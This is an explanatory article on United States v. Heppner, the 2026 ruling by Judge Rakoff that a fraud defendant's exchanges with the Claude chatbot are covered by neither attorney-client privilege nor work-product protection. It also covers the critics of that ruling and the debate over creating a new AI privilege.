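# United States v. Heppner: The New York Ruling That Conversations with an AI Chatbot Are Not Privileged

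## The case, the ruling and the two protections at issue

*United States v. Heppner* is a criminal fraud case in the Southern District of New York, the federal district court in Manhattan. Lawyers know it mainly for a pretrial ruling about an AI chatbot. On 10 February 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff ruled from the bench that prosecutors could read approximately 31 documents recording exchanges between the defendant, Bradley Heppner, and Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Rakoff gave his reasons on 17 February in a twelve-page opinion, *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner* (2026).

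Heppner's lawyers claimed two protections for these papers, which Rakoff called the AI Documents. Attorney-client privilege lets a client refuse to disclose confidential communications with a lawyer made to get or give legal advice. Work product is material prepared because of expected litigation, and opponents usually cannot demand it. Rakoff held that neither protection applied. Neither he nor the parties knew of an earlier decision on the point, so he called it "a question of first impression nationwide", meaning one that no court has yet answered.

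### From subpoena to ruling

Heppner, a Dallas financier, founded Beneficient, a company that offered wealthy clients cash for investments they could not easily sell. He also chaired GWG Holdings, a listed company that raised money by selling bonds, largely to small investors and retirees. Prosecutors accused him of inventing a $141 million debt that Beneficient supposedly owed to an outside lender, and of persuading GWG's board to send Beneficient money to pay it down. The lender was a shell company that Heppner controlled. *Public Company CEO And Chairman Convicted Of Fraud*, a summary of the trial evidence from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, puts the sum he extracted at more than $150 million. Trevor Bach's *Beneficient founder Brad Heppner convicted in $150M fraud scheme* (2026) reports that GWG's bankruptcy in 2022 harmed more than 15,000 bondholders.

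In 2025 Heppner received a subpoena from a grand jury, the panel of citizens that hears prosecutors' evidence in private and decides whether to bring charges. Discussions between the government and his lawyers, from the firm Quinn Emanuel Urquhart & Sullivan, made clear that he was the target of the investigation. Heppner then began to work on his defence with Claude, when lawyers were already advising him but charges had not yet been filed. He typed in facts, the government's allegations and things his lawyers had told him, and used Claude to prepare reports on the factual and legal arguments he might make. He gave these reports to his lawyers.

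That description comes from the lawyers, and Rakoff's account of the documents relies on what they told the government and the court. The Kansas Reflector's column *Does Claude dream of electric gavels?* counts "31 conversations", whereas Rakoff wrote of documents that record communications, and the defence spoke of reports. Rakoff did not say how many chat sessions produced the documents, or how much of the text Heppner typed himself.

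The grand jury indicted Heppner on 28 October 2025 on five charges: securities fraud, wire fraud, conspiracy to commit both, lying to auditors, and falsifying corporate records. FBI agents arrested him in Texas on 4 November, the day the court unsealed the indictment. (Rakoff's opinion gives both 4 November and the following day for the arrest; the prosecutors' case page, *US v. Heppner, 25 Cr. 503* (2025), from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, gives 4 November.) The agents searched his home under a warrant and seized papers and electronic devices. He pleaded not guilty on 10 November and was released on bond.

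His lawyers then told prosecutors that the seized material included the AI Documents, and claimed privilege over them. They listed the documents on a privilege log, which identifies each document a party wants to withhold and the reason for withholding it. As the law firm Debevoise reports in *SDNY Rules AI-Generated Documents Are Not Protected by Privilege* (2026), they described the documents in the log as AI-generated analysis "conveying facts to counsel" so that Heppner could obtain legal advice. They told prosecutors that the documents were privileged because Heppner had given Claude information he had learned from his lawyers, had created the documents in order to talk to his lawyers, and had later shared the contents with them.

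Under a written agreement with the defence, the government held the AI Documents apart from everything else and promised not to inspect them until the judge had decided on the claim.

On 6 February 2026 the government moved for a ruling that neither protection applied. Heppner's side filed no written response before the hearing four days later, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Public AI Use Not Privileged*. At the hearing Rakoff said he was "not seeing remotely any basis" for the privilege claim, according to Law360's *AI Docs Sent By Exec To Attys Not Privileged, Judge Says*. He was a little more guarded in his written opinion, where he found that the documents lacked at least two of the three elements of privilege, "if not all three", and allowed that the remaining one was perhaps a closer call.

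The speed of the decision affects how much weight it deserves. Rakoff decided a new question four days after the motion, with a written brief from only one side. He answered some published commentary and addressed two authorities that the defence raised at the hearing, but nobody had given him the best case for protection in writing. A later judge who receives fuller argument has good reason to reconsider the question.

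### What the privilege covers

For the definition of attorney-client privilege Rakoff went to *United States v. Mejia*, a 2011 decision of the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, which hears appeals from the federal courts of New York, Connecticut and Vermont. *Mejia* has three elements:

1. The communication is between a client and the client's attorney.
2. They intend it to be confidential, and they do in fact keep it confidential.
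3. Its purpose is to obtain or provide legal advice.

All three must be present. If an executive writes to a lawyer to ask whether a payment was lawful, and neither shows the letter to anyone else, the letter is privileged. If the executive sends the same letter to a business partner who has no part in the legal advice, that letter is not privileged, because the partner is not a lawyer. The privilege covers only the communication, so prosecutors may still prove the payment itself through bank records or a witness.

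Rakoff concluded that the AI Documents did not meet the *Mejia* test for attorney-client privilege because Claude is not an attorney, Heppner could not reasonably expect confidentiality under Anthropic's privacy policy, and he had not gone to Claude for legal advice. Critics have objected to each of these reasons.

Courts read the attorney-client privilege narrowly because it keeps out relevant evidence, which may be the most telling evidence there is, since people are frank with their lawyers. Courts accept this loss because a lawyer cannot advise well without knowing all the facts, and clients would hold back if an opponent could later read what they had said. The privilege therefore extends only as far as needed to encourage that frankness. Rakoff quoted an earlier Second Circuit decision that "all relevant proof is essential" to a complete record and to public confidence in justice. A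 person who claims the privilege has to show that it applies, and a doubtful case tends to end in disclosure. This hurt Heppner because his lawyers were asking the court to protect exchanges in which no lawyer took part, and a judge who starts from a narrow reading is unlikely to extend the privilege that far on his own initiative.

### Work product and waiver

Work product is a separate protection, and it can cover material that is not a communication. If a lawyer interviews a witness and then writes a private memorandum on how the witness would come across at trial, the memorandum is work product even though the lawyer has not shared it with the client, because the lawyer wrote it with a trial in mind. Unlike privilege, work product protection depends on litigation being under way or expected. Advice on drafting an ordinary contract can therefore be privileged without being work product.

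Work product protection is also easier to overcome than attorney-client privilege. Rakoff quoted the Second Circuit, which called it a "qualified protection". In civil cases, an opponent can sometimes obtain work product by showing a substantial need for it and no other reasonable way to get the equivalent. Opinion work product, which reveals mental impressions, theories or strategy, gets the strongest protection.

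American courts disagree about whose work the work product doctrine protects. Rakoff understood its purpose as protecting lawyers' thinking, so he asked whether counsel had prepared the AI Documents or had them prepared, and whether they showed counsel's strategy. He answered no to both questions and concluded that the doctrine did not protect the documents, even assuming Heppner had written them in anticipation of litigation.

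Waiver is the loss of an existing protection through the holder's own conduct, usually by disclosing the material to someone else. In *Heppner*, Rakoff found that the exchanges with Claude were not privileged when they took place and that the documents never qualified as work product, so there was no protection to waive. Much commentary on the case confuses waiver with the absence of protection. *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor*, an article from the NDNY-FCBA, a bar association in upstate New York, describes the court as finding that Heppner's use of Claude waived both privilege and work product over everything he typed and everything he got back.

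Rakoff discussed waiver only in a footnote. The defence had mentioned in passing that the AI Documents incorporated information from Quinn Emanuel, and what a lawyer tells a client may well be privileged. Rakoff replied that even if some of that information was privileged, Heppner gave up the privilege when he typed it into Claude, because he thereby disclosed it to outsiders, and it made no difference that these were a chatbot and its maker.

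If a client types one sentence of a lawyer's advice into a chatbot, the waiver described in the footnote might cover only that sentence, the whole letter it was copied from, or everything the lawyer wrote on the same subject. Steptoe points out that Rakoff did not decide which, and that he did not examine whether Claude's output revealed the lawyers' advice or merely drew on it. He did not need to, because the government had asked only for the AI Documents. The scope of the waiver made no practical difference to Heppner, but it could decide the case for a company whose employee has pasted in a page of counsel's memorandum.

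### A search warrant and a discovery request

How the government obtained the documents also affected the result. Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must give the other relevant material on request. The party that holds the documents searches them, produces what the rules require and withholds what they exempt. A judge authorises a search warrant in advance, on a showing of probable cause, and agents then take what it covers, so the owner does not choose what to hand over.

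Privilege applies whether the government seizes a document or requests it, which is why the two sides agreed to set the AI Documents aside after the search. Some protections, however, limit only what a party must produce on request. The team led by Heppner's lawyer Benjamin O'Neil relied on one of these, Rule 16(b)(2)(A) of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure. A defendant who obtains discovery from the government may have to provide some in return. The rule exempts reports, memoranda and other documents that the defendant, or the defendant's lawyer or agent, made while investigating or defending the case.

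On their face, those words fit the AI Documents fairly well, since a defendant made these reports while preparing his defence. The rule mentions the defendant separately from the lawyer, so it does not require a lawyer to have ordered the work. But Rakoff held that it did not apply, because the government had never requested the documents in discovery and Heppner had never produced them. Agents had seized them under a warrant whose validity the defence did not challenge.

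If the agents had not found the reports, prosecutors might not have been able to get them. The government would have had to request them, and the wording of Rule 16 would have been an obstacle whether or not the reports were privileged. Civil lawsuits have no search warrants and follow different rules for requesting documents, so a civil judge considering the same kind of document is deciding a slightly different question.

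### How narrow the question was

Rakoff ruled that neither protection covers a user's communications with a "publicly available AI platform" that take place "in connection with a pending criminal investigation". News reports and law-firm bulletins soon described the decision more broadly, as a ruling that conversations with a chatbot are not privileged.

The phrases "publicly available" and "pending criminal investigation" both narrow the ruling. "Publicly available" points to a consumer account on the provider's public terms. An enterprise service raises different facts about confidentiality, because its contract may bar the provider from training on the data, disclosing it or storing it. "Pending criminal investigation" leaves out civil suits, regulatory filings and the everyday legal questions of a business. The facts of the case narrow the ruling further. Heppner had lawyers, so Rakoff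 did not have to consider pro se litigants, who represent themselves. Heppner also acted on his own, so the judge did not have to rule on clients who use a chatbot on a lawyer's instructions.

Practising lawyers immediately noticed gaps in the ruling. Bloomberg Law's *Client's AI Chats Aren't Privileged. What's the Rule for Counsel?* lists three situations that Rakoff did not specifically address: a lawyer who creates the documents with AI, a client who does so at the lawyer's request, and a client who uses a secure enterprise platform. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *Courts Grapple with Privilege Implications of AI*, Rakoff also did not consider whether Heppner himself had opted out of letting Anthropic train on his material, as Claude's settings allow, or whether any human at Anthropic would ever have looked at it. Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026) rejects the claim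 that using generative AI on a legal matter automatically waives privilege as an overstatement of what the court held.

These warnings are right about the holding, the part of the decision that settles the dispute, but they are less reassuring about the reasoning. Rakoff wrote that the absence of an attorney was enough to defeat the privilege claim, and that a user and a platform such as Claude could not have the kind of relationship privilege requires. Neither statement depends on the consumer terms or on the criminal investigation. A judge who adopted both in full could refuse privilege to a client working alone on the most secure enterprise account, though a judge who kept to the question as Rakoff framed it could grant it.

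Other judges do not have to follow *Heppner*. A district court is the lowest tier of the general federal courts, and its rulings decide the dispute between the parties but do not bind any other court, or even another judge of the same district. Lawyers cite them for their persuasive force. The defence's second authority in *Heppner* was one such ruling, *Shih v. Petal Card*, a 2021 decision in which a magistrate judge of the same Manhattan court had protected a litigant's material without requiring that a lawyer direct the work. Rakoff noted that *Shih* did not bind him and respectfully declined to follow it. A federal court in Michigan reached the opposite result from *Heppner* on work product that same month. A decision of the Second Circuit would bind the federal trial courts of its three states, and only the Supreme Court could settle the matter for the whole country.

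### What defence counsel conceded

Much of the result rests on things that Heppner's lawyers admitted, or did not contest.

Heppner's lawyers conceded that they had not directed him to use Claude. A lawyer's instruction to do a piece of work, known as direction of counsel, can bring someone else's work within the lawyer's protection. Rakoff relied on the lack of such an instruction both in deciding that Heppner had not sought legal advice in the relevant sense and in refusing work-product protection. If the lawyers had given one, he wrote, Claude "might arguably" have counted as something like a professional who assists the lawyer.

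Heppner's lawyers also conceded that he had prepared the documents of his own volition, so Rakoff concluded that he had not acted as their agent. They accepted that the documents "affect" the defence strategy but did not "reflect" it at the time Heppner made them. The lawyers learned something from the documents, but a prosecutor who read them would not be reading the lawyers' plan. That concession was almost enough to defeat the work-product claim, because Rakoff thinks the protection exists to shield lawyers' thinking.

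Two further points went uncontested. The defence did not argue that Claude is an attorney, and it did not attack the search warrant.

The admission about direction reached the judge in an unusual way, through a prosecutor's notes of a phone call, as the lawyer Michael Berman traced in *A.I. Privilege, Heppner, and How Did the Court Learn About the Absence* (2026). The prosecutor, Alexandra Rothman, took the notes while speaking with O'Neil on 2 February 2026, four days before the motion, and the government attached them to its motion as an exhibit. They are in shorthand, and most of the page is blacked out. The passage on Claude consists largely of O'Neil's argument for privilege. O'Neil told Rothman that Heppner used Claude to consolidate his thoughts and made every report for the "express purpose of talking to counsel", using information that counsel had first discussed with him. The passage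 ends with the remark that Quinn Emanuel did not direct Heppner to run the searches.

The defence's best facts and the admission that undid them came from the same telephone call. Berman does not fault O'Neil for the admission. It may have been necessary, and dates on the files or other evidence might have shown the same thing. O'Neil confirmed the point before Rakoff at the hearing. Berman quotes an account by the lawyers Joel Cohen and Douglas Nadjari that O'Neil also said there that he had been unaware Heppner was creating the documents with an AI platform. If that is accurate, the defence had also given up any argument that its lawyers had tacitly approved his use of it.

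Debevoise's *Update: Judge Rakoff Issues Written Opinion that AI-Generated Documents Are Not Protected* (2026) lists four points that Rakoff accepted: Heppner wrote to Claude in anticipation of litigation, included information from counsel, intended to share the results with counsel, and did share them. On most of these points, however, Rakoff only assumed that the defence was right, in order to show that it would lose anyway. The distinction has some practical use for later litigants. Rakoff found that good intentions and later sharing were not enough on these facts, but he did not make findings about what Heppner had in mind while he typed.

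The work product ruling depends almost entirely on the concessions. If counsel had directed Heppner to use Claude, or if the documents had revealed counsel's strategy, Rakoff could have reached the opposite result under his own test. The privilege ruling depends on them less, because the terms of Anthropic's privacy policy and Claude's lack of a licence to practise law also weakened that claim, and both could be established without a concession.

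### The trial and its aftermath

The government had won access to the AI Documents, but using them at trial could endanger its case. At the February hearing, Law360 reported, O'Neil argued that if prosecutors did so, his own firm could become a witness, presumably because the documents contained what its lawyers had told Heppner and because he had sent them to the firm. A lawyer generally may not act as both advocate and witness in the same trial. Rakoff called O'Neil's argument "an interesting point" and told him that he had now put the government on notice. The judge suggested that if the firm became a witness mid-trial, there would be a risk of a mistrial.

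The trial, first set for 6 April, began on 21 April 2026 and lasted three weeks. According to case summaries in Law360's *USA v. Heppner*, defence counsel told jurors in the opening days that Heppner had not committed the fraud, and a childhood friend of his testified to having fabricated emails and signed false documents about the shell company. On 7 May the jury convicted Heppner of securities fraud, wire fraud, conspiracy to commit them, and false statements to auditors.

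Those were all four counts before the jury, as Carpenter reported in *Executive with Kansas political ties guilty of fraud in $150M scheme* (2026). The indictment had contained a fifth, falsifying records, and HPPR's *Former executive of company with unique Kansas bank charter goes on trial* (2026) still listed it among the charges when the trial opened. Neither the prosecutors' announcement nor any of the news reports on the verdict explains what happened to it.

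It is unknown whether prosecutors ever used the AI Documents or whether the documents played any part in the conviction. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, describes the evidence, including backdated papers and altered board minutes, but does not mention Claude. Carpenter and Trevor Bach both recall the February ruling in their reports on the verdict, but neither reports that jurors saw the documents. Carpenter does write that the ruling kept Heppner from shielding them "from the jury", but Rakoff had decided only that the government could inspect them.

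Heppner, who was 60 at the time of the verdict, faces up to 20 years in prison on each of three counts and up to five on the conspiracy count. He remained free on bail after the trial. The court first set sentencing for 7 October 2026, then moved it to 21 October. In the week before the new date, Rakoff allowed him to part with O'Neil and the rest of the Quinn Emanuel team after what court records called a "complete breakdown in communications". His new lawyers are Jonathan Bach and Alexandra Shapiro, who earlier defended the cryptocurrency founder Sam Bankman-Fried. On 21 October the court adjourned the sentencing without setting a new date. The latest report, *GWG's Heppner hires Puff Daddy's attorneys as criminal sentencing looms* (Kelly, 2026), was published the next day and adds that Heppner reportedly plans to appeal.

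A federal defendant ordinarily cannot appeal a conviction before sentencing, so the adjournment also postpones any review by the Second Circuit. Even on appeal, the court may not decide whether Heppner's exchanges with Claude were protected, and his new lawyers would first have to raise the issue. If the jury never saw the AI Documents, the court could find that any mistake in Rakoff's February ruling made no difference to the verdict, without deciding whether the ruling was correct.

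## Whether privilege needs a human lawyer

Rakoff's first reason for denying the privilege takes up about a page of his opinion. It reaches further than his other reasons, because it would apply to any chatbot on any contract terms. In steps, the argument is:

1. Attorney-client privilege covers only communications between a client and the client's attorney.
2. The AI Documents record communications between Heppner and Claude.
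3. Claude is not an attorney.
4. The privilege therefore does not cover the AI Documents.

Rakoff wrote that the fact that Claude is not an attorney "alone disposes" of the privilege claim. If so, the claim would have failed even with a stricter privacy policy or firm proof that Heppner meant to consult his lawyers. The government had filed an exhibit in which Claude, asked whether it could give legal advice, answered that it was not a lawyer. Rakoff also quoted a 2025 ruling from the copyright litigation against OpenAI, in which a judge of the same court wrote that the privilege does not protect discussions of legal issues between two non-attorneys.

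Some of the opinion's sharpest critics accept this point. Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, imagine that Heppner had typed "securities fraud defense strategies" into Google and given his lawyers the printout, or had discussed his case with a well-informed friend who was not a lawyer. He would have had no privilege in either case. They think Rakoff should have stopped there, without addressing confidentiality. Kemp, in *The First Federal AI Privilege Ruling Gets the Right Result*, also finds the outcome correct on two sufficient grounds and criticizes only the confidentiality analysis.

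The weak point is the word "only" in the first step. American courts have long applied the privilege to some conversations with people who are not lawyers, such as interpreters who help client and lawyer understand each other. *AI Privilege and the Legal Services Crisis*, a September 2026 paper by the law professors Roth and Wexler, adds that a client who confides in an impostor keeps the privilege if the client reasonably believed that the impostor was a licensed attorney. Because an impostor has no licence and answers to no bar association, the law in that case protects the client's reasonable attempt to get a lawyer's help.

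Neither exception clearly helps Heppner, who had no reason to think that Claude was a lawyer. But if the exceptions are sound, a court cannot reject a privilege claim just because no lawyer took part in the conversation. It also has to consider how the conversation related to getting a lawyer's help. Roth and Wexler want judges to ask whether the conversation was necessary for getting that help, and they concede that Heppner might have lost under their test too.

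### Software, or someone to talk to

A more common objection disputes the second step, that Heppner was communicating with Claude at all. A client who writes to a lawyer in a cloud word processor sends every sentence to a technology company's servers, and nobody describes this as a conversation with the company. If Claude is the same general kind of software, Heppner was using it to write rather than communicating with it, and it doesn't matter that Claude has no licence to practise law.

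Rakoff knew the argument and gave two answers. One was that using a word processor is not "intrinsically privileged" either. He is right, since a letter typed in Google Docs still has to pass the usual test for privilege. Proving that Claude is a tool would therefore remove an obstacle for Heppner, but it would not make the documents privileged, because he would still have to connect them to his lawyers.

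Rakoff's other answer drew on Ira Robbins's essay *Against an AI Privilege*, which the digest of a Harvard law and technology journal had published in November 2025. On Robbins's view, all recognised privileges require "a trusting human relationship". For lawyers, that means a relationship with a licensed professional who owes fiduciary duties (duties to put the client's interests first) and can be disciplined for breaking them. Rakoff added that no such relationship exists, or could exist, between a user and a platform such as Claude.

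That may well be true, but Robbins was arguing against a new privilege for AI conversations, under which the AI would take the lawyer's place. The lack of a trusting relationship with the AI is a serious difficulty for that proposal. People who compare Claude with a word processor rely instead on Heppner's relationship with Quinn Emanuel, which was human, professional and subject to discipline. A letter to counsel typed on a word processor is privileged even though nobody has a trusting relationship with the word processor.

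Rakoff's own remarks about handwritten notes make the difficulty plainer. Later in the opinion he distinguished the AI Documents from confidential notes that a client prepares for a lawyer, and cited *United States v. DeFonte*, a 2006 decision of the Second Circuit, for comparison. The difference, he wrote, was that Heppner had first shared the equivalent of his notes with a third party. Yet no attorney is present when a client writes notes on a pad. If such notes can be privileged, then the lack of an attorney does not dispose of a claim alone, and what sank the AI Documents was the sharing. (Curl and Kshirsagar doubt that a legal pad would have fared better if agents had seized it before Heppner gave it to his lawyers.)

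So the first ground depends on the confidentiality finding more than Rakoff acknowledged, and both depend on whether typing to Claude counts as telling someone something. Rakoff was inconsistent on that question. Curl and Kshirsagar observe that he treated Claude as software when considering whether it could be in a professional relationship, but as a third party who hears secrets when considering confidentiality.

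Elizabeth Guo, writing on the *Harvard Law Review*'s blog in March 2026, based the tool argument on precedent. As Roth and Wexler describe the piece, Guo cited cases in which courts had applied the privilege to notes that clients made in Google Docs or Google Slides before speaking to counsel, and in which the judges seemed to find it immaterial that these products are not attorneys. Guo would treat a client's confidential use of AI to prepare for such a conversation as a similar kind of note-taking. The privilege would then depend on whether the client kept the exchange confidential and used it to prepare for talking to a lawyer, which a court would not consider under a flat rule that Claude is not an attorney.

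Bridget Mary McCormack and Shlomo Klapper went further in an April 2026 article called *The Machine Isn't the Interlocutor*. McCormack is a former chief justice of Michigan, and Klapper, who once worked at Quinn Emanuel, founded an AI company that serves courts. They argue that sharing a secret with a third party matters because that person may testify about it, have to produce it, or choose to pass it on, and that Claude can do none of these things.

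Three lawyers, Michael Langan, Mia Herrera and Tara Nugent, defended the ruling against its critics in the article published by the NDNY-FCBA. They could find no authority in the article for that list of risks. They also point to chatbots that remember earlier sessions. Such a chatbot can recall what a user typed, and a court might compel disclosure of it much as it would compel a witness to testify. They say that anyone who replies that a machine cannot be a witness because it is not human is assuming the point in dispute. A chatbot also does more than store or transmit text, since it composes new replies, some of them false. However, the dictionary they cite defines "interlocutor" as "a person who takes part in a dialog", and the word "person" helps the other side.

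Heppner asked the chatbot for arguments and got them. Roth and Wexler, who think the privilege ruling is wrong, accept that clients use chatbots to acquire expertise as well as to arrange their own thoughts, and that a notepad is therefore a poor comparison. If the comparison held, they point out, a client could keep entirely gratuitous prompts secret merely by showing confidentiality and a legal purpose. They suggest a range, with Google Docs at one end, a human expert at the other and the legal database Westlaw somewhere between. A New York City Bar Association task force has a similar doubt. The rules for lawyers' use of cloud storage and email are settled, but its *The Intersection of Artificial Intelligence, Privacy, and Privilege* leaves open how far they apply to systems whose purpose is to engage with what the user writes.

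Even if Claude counts as an interlocutor, it doesn't follow that the conversations must be disclosed. An accountant is also an interlocutor, and the privilege sometimes survives an accountant's help. A court that treats Claude as an interlocutor therefore has a reason to ask whether the exchange served the lawyer's work. Rakoff's first ground, taken literally, would rule out privilege without considering that question.

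### A letter written with a built-in assistant

The two views differ most over an ordinary letter to a lawyer. Many email and document programs now include AI tools, and Curl and Kshirsagar warn that clients may inadvertently share sensitive information with these tools while drafting something for counsel. A client under investigation for unpaid tax, for example, might write to a lawyer in an online editor with a built-in AI assistant.

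Once sent, the letter is a communication from client to attorney, and nothing in *Heppner* casts doubt on that. It is uncertain whether privilege covers what the client and the assistant exchanged while drafting it, if a record survives on the client's computer or with the editor's provider.

If the assistant only underlines a misspelt word, a model has processed the letter, but the client has not asked anyone anything, and it would be strained to call this a communication with a non-attorney. If a client who is more comfortable in Spanish asks the assistant to translate a paragraph into English, the request and reply are enough for an exchange with Claude as Rakoff described one. But the assistant is then doing an interpreter's work, and Roth and Wexler stress that in the leading Second Circuit decision on the subject, the court saw no significant difference between an interpreter the lawyer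 supplies and one the client brings.

Suppose a client using an AI assistant to draft a letter to a lawyer then asks it whether the unreported payments were really taxable, and pastes its three paragraphs on possible defences into the letter. The client has now sought a legal opinion from something other than the lawyer. The paragraphs are privileged in the letter, but if a court follows *Heppner*, the copy in the assistant's history probably is not, because Judge Rakoff held that sending unprivileged material to counsel does not make it privileged.

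The law already allows the same words to be privileged in one place and open to a prosecutor in another. Roth and Wexler imagine a client who tells a lawyer "I robbed the bank" and writes the same sentence in a diary the next night. The conversation is privileged, but agents who find the diary under a warrant may read the confession.

Courts would do better to distinguish between using AI to help tell a lawyer something and taking its advice in place of the lawyer's. Refusing privilege whenever a client used an AI tool on a text would expose the drafts of many ordinary letters, while protecting everything a client did in a particular program would cover long sessions of legal research in which no lawyer took part. The distinction is not clean, because a client may ask the assistant, in a single prompt, to make a letter clearer and to point out any defence it has missed.

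Robbins thinks that working out the purpose of AI conversations afterwards would be unworkable at the scale of the internet, because they serve so many purposes at once. But judges examine only the documents listed in a privilege log, and in Heppner's case there were about 31.

According to Bloomberg Law's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege’s Fragility in AI Era* (2026), Rakoff's reasoning also extends to some enterprise services that let non-lawyer employees ask legal questions. If an employee sends questions to a chatbot and never to the legal department, the company cannot even compare them to a draft letter to a lawyer.

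### The case for a new privilege, and against it

The dispute so far has been about how far an existing privilege extends, but Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wanted a new one. In a post of 5 June 2025, quoted by Roth and Wexler, he wrote of the need for "something like 'AI privilege'" and said he thought talking to an AI should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor. In July he described the law as it stood, telling the podcaster Theo Von that conversations with ChatGPT have no legal privilege. *Between a psychologist, a lawyer, and ChatGPT*, by two Israeli lawyers, Naker and Enoch, takes up that remark and asks whether they should.

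OpenAI had its own interest in a privilege for AI conversations, because it might have given the company a ground for resisting demands for its users' chats, whether or not it helped the users. On 13 May 2025, three weeks before the post, a court had ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs for the copyright litigation.

Robbins argues against a privilege for conversations with AI. He finds four features in the privileges that courts already recognise: a trusting human relationship, a duty of confidentiality that binds the person who hears the secret, communication for the protected purpose, and a public interest strong enough to outweigh the lost evidence. He finds none of them in conversations with AI. He also writes that nobody suggests a privilege for calculators, although they can do an accountant's arithmetic.

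The duty of confidentiality is the easiest of the four to supply. Robbins objects that a provider's privacy promises are contracts it can change, and that they are not backed by professional discipline. But a legislature could impose the duty by statute, and he favours laws that limit what providers may keep and use. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Privilege* argues that it is hard to justify keeping chats from a court while the provider examines them for training or advertising, so a credible privilege might have to forbid providers to read protected conversations or make it technically impossible.

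A statute cannot make a user's relationship with a chatbot human, but how much that matters depends on why the law protects relationships. Naker and Enoch note that many privileges derive from the identity and qualifications of the person confided in, and conclude that the question may become whether AI should have legal personality. This seems to require more than is necessary, because attorney-client privilege belongs to the client, and lawmakers could likewise give a privilege to the user without giving the AI any legal status. They would have to be persuaded that people need to speak freely to it.

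Evidence for that need is thin. One defence of attorney-client privilege is that it deprives courts of little evidence, because without it clients would never have made the damaging statements. This argument is weaker for chatbots because, as Robbins points out, people already tell them a great deal without privilege. Heppner did so while he knew he was the target of a criminal investigation. A privilege would therefore deprive courts of evidence that exists without it. *Heppner* could change this if enough users hear of the ruling and stop confiding in chatbots, but nobody has yet measured any such effect.

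The other argument for a privilege is about money. People who can pay for human help often keep the privilege when they use it. Curl and Kshirsagar list hourly rates of $50 to $150 for an interpreter in a legal setting, $100 to $200 for a paralegal, and $300 to $500 for a forensic accountant. An AI tool does some of this work for much less, but under Rakoff's ruling a client who relies on one may lose protection that a richer client would keep.

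Roth and Wexler begin with people who cannot afford a lawyer. San Francisco's public defenders were so overloaded in 2026 that they risked jail for contempt rather than take new cases. Some people accused of minor crimes have no lawyer and must decide alone whether to plead guilty. The Constitution gives no general right to a lawyer in civil cases, even to someone who could go to jail.

The access-to-justice argument is strong, but it applies differently depending on whether the person has a lawyer. A generous reading of the existing privilege might help a client with an overworked public defender, since a chatbot that organises the facts does assist a lawyer. Someone with no lawyer would not be helped by that reading, because there are no legal services for the chatbot to assist. For that person the choice is between a new privilege and work-product protection, which two federal courts have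 already extended to civil litigants representing themselves. Partly for this reason, the argument supports a new privilege less directly than it first appears. Roth and Wexler want judges to apply the existing doctrines properly and to create something new only if those fail.

Robbins also fears that litigants would run documents through an AI system and then claim privilege over the result. This is the weakest of his objections. Clients could try the same thing with lawyers, but a document does not gain protection merely because someone sends it to counsel. Rakoff applied that rule to Heppner, and a court could also apply it to a document pasted into a chatbot. Courts could likewise carry over exceptions to attorney-client privilege, such as the one for exchanges that enable a crime or fraud. Roth and Wexler mention a suspect in killings in Florida who asked ChatGPT how best to conceal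 the crime, and they have no doubt that such prompts should remain available to prosecutors.

Robbins's worry about cost is harder to dismiss, because each claim of an AI privilege would bring its own dispute over scope, waiver and exceptions. The International Center for Law & Economics also points to disputes over conversations with mixed purposes, stored memories and records of AI agents' actions. Instead of a privilege, Robbins proposes laws that limit how long providers keep sensitive conversations and how they use them, backed by audits and penalties. Judges would use redaction and private review to control disclosure in court.

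Those laws would address many complaints about privacy, but they would have done little for Heppner, because agents took the AI Documents from his home. Even the strictest limits on Anthropic would not have stopped agents from seizing the copies in his own possession.

### How a federal court could create one

In Above the Law's *AI Research Can Be Used Against Clients In Court. It Shouldn’t Be* (2026), a lawyer who wants her clients to use AI asked why "we" cannot simply declare a privilege. Federal judges can come close to doing so, because Rule 501 of the Federal Rules of Evidence contains no list of privileges. Unless the Constitution, a federal statute or a Supreme Court rule provides otherwise, the rule leaves privilege to the common law, which judges develop in the light of "reason and experience". Roth and Wexler write that any federal district judge could therefore recognise an AI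 privilege on finding that it "promotes sufficiently important interests to outweigh the need for probative evidence".

That wording comes from *Jaffee v. Redmond*, the 1996 case in which the Supreme Court recognised a privilege for psychotherapy. A police officer had shot a man dead and then saw a licensed social worker for counselling. The man's estate sued the officer and sought the notes of the sessions. The Court refused to order their disclosure, reasoning that therapy works only if patients can speak in confidence, that the public has an interest in their treatment, and that little evidence would be lost, because patients who feared disclosure would not make the admissions. It also relied on the fact that every state had by then adopted some form of the privilege.

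The case for privileging AI conversations is currently weak on most of these points. Robbins reads *Jaffee* as resting on the near-uniform practice of the states and on a clinical consensus that treatment needs confidentiality. He contrasts it with *University of Pennsylvania v. EEOC*, in which the Court declined to create a privilege for academic peer review because the case for one was weak. Nobody has comparable evidence that useful legal help from a chatbot depends on confidentiality. Courts would probably also lose some evidence if these conversations were privileged, for the reason already given.

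*Jaffee* does not rule out a privilege for conversations with an AI as clearly as Robbins suggests. The Court spoke of a relationship because the case was about one, but the balancing test in the passage Roth and Wexler quote is about interests. A judge willing to recognize such a privilege would probably want a narrow claim, in which a person with no lawyer seeks legal advice from a service whose operator cannot read the conversation. Heppner did not present that claim. His lawyers invoked the two existing protections, so Rakoff did not need to decide whether Rule 501 allowed a third.

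Because *Jaffee* gave such weight to state law, bills in state legislatures also matter to federal courts. In January 2026, before Rakoff ruled, four Republicans and a Democrat introduced one in Arizona. Arizona House of Representatives' *House Bill 2410* (2026) would make a person's communication with an artificial intelligence privileged if the person would have been entitled to privilege "had the person sought the advice from a human professional". According to Arizona State Senate's *Fact Sheet for H.B. 2410* (2026), the House passed it by 53 votes to 4 on 23 February, six days after Rakoff's written opinion. A Senate committee held it on 11 March, and BillTrack50 (2026) lists it as dead from 14 June.

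Under the bill, a court would imagine a human in the machine's place. This would answer Rakoff's first ground by supplying the missing lawyer, and the exceptions to each existing privilege could presumably be imagined too. Arizona's privilege for behavioural health professionals, for example, has an exception for clients who are a clear and imminent danger. But the sentence does not define artificial intelligence, or specify whether a provider may go on reading the protected conversations or whether the user must have tried to keep them confidential. The bill would not have helped Heppner even if he had lived in Arizona, because federal privilege law governs a federal prosecution.

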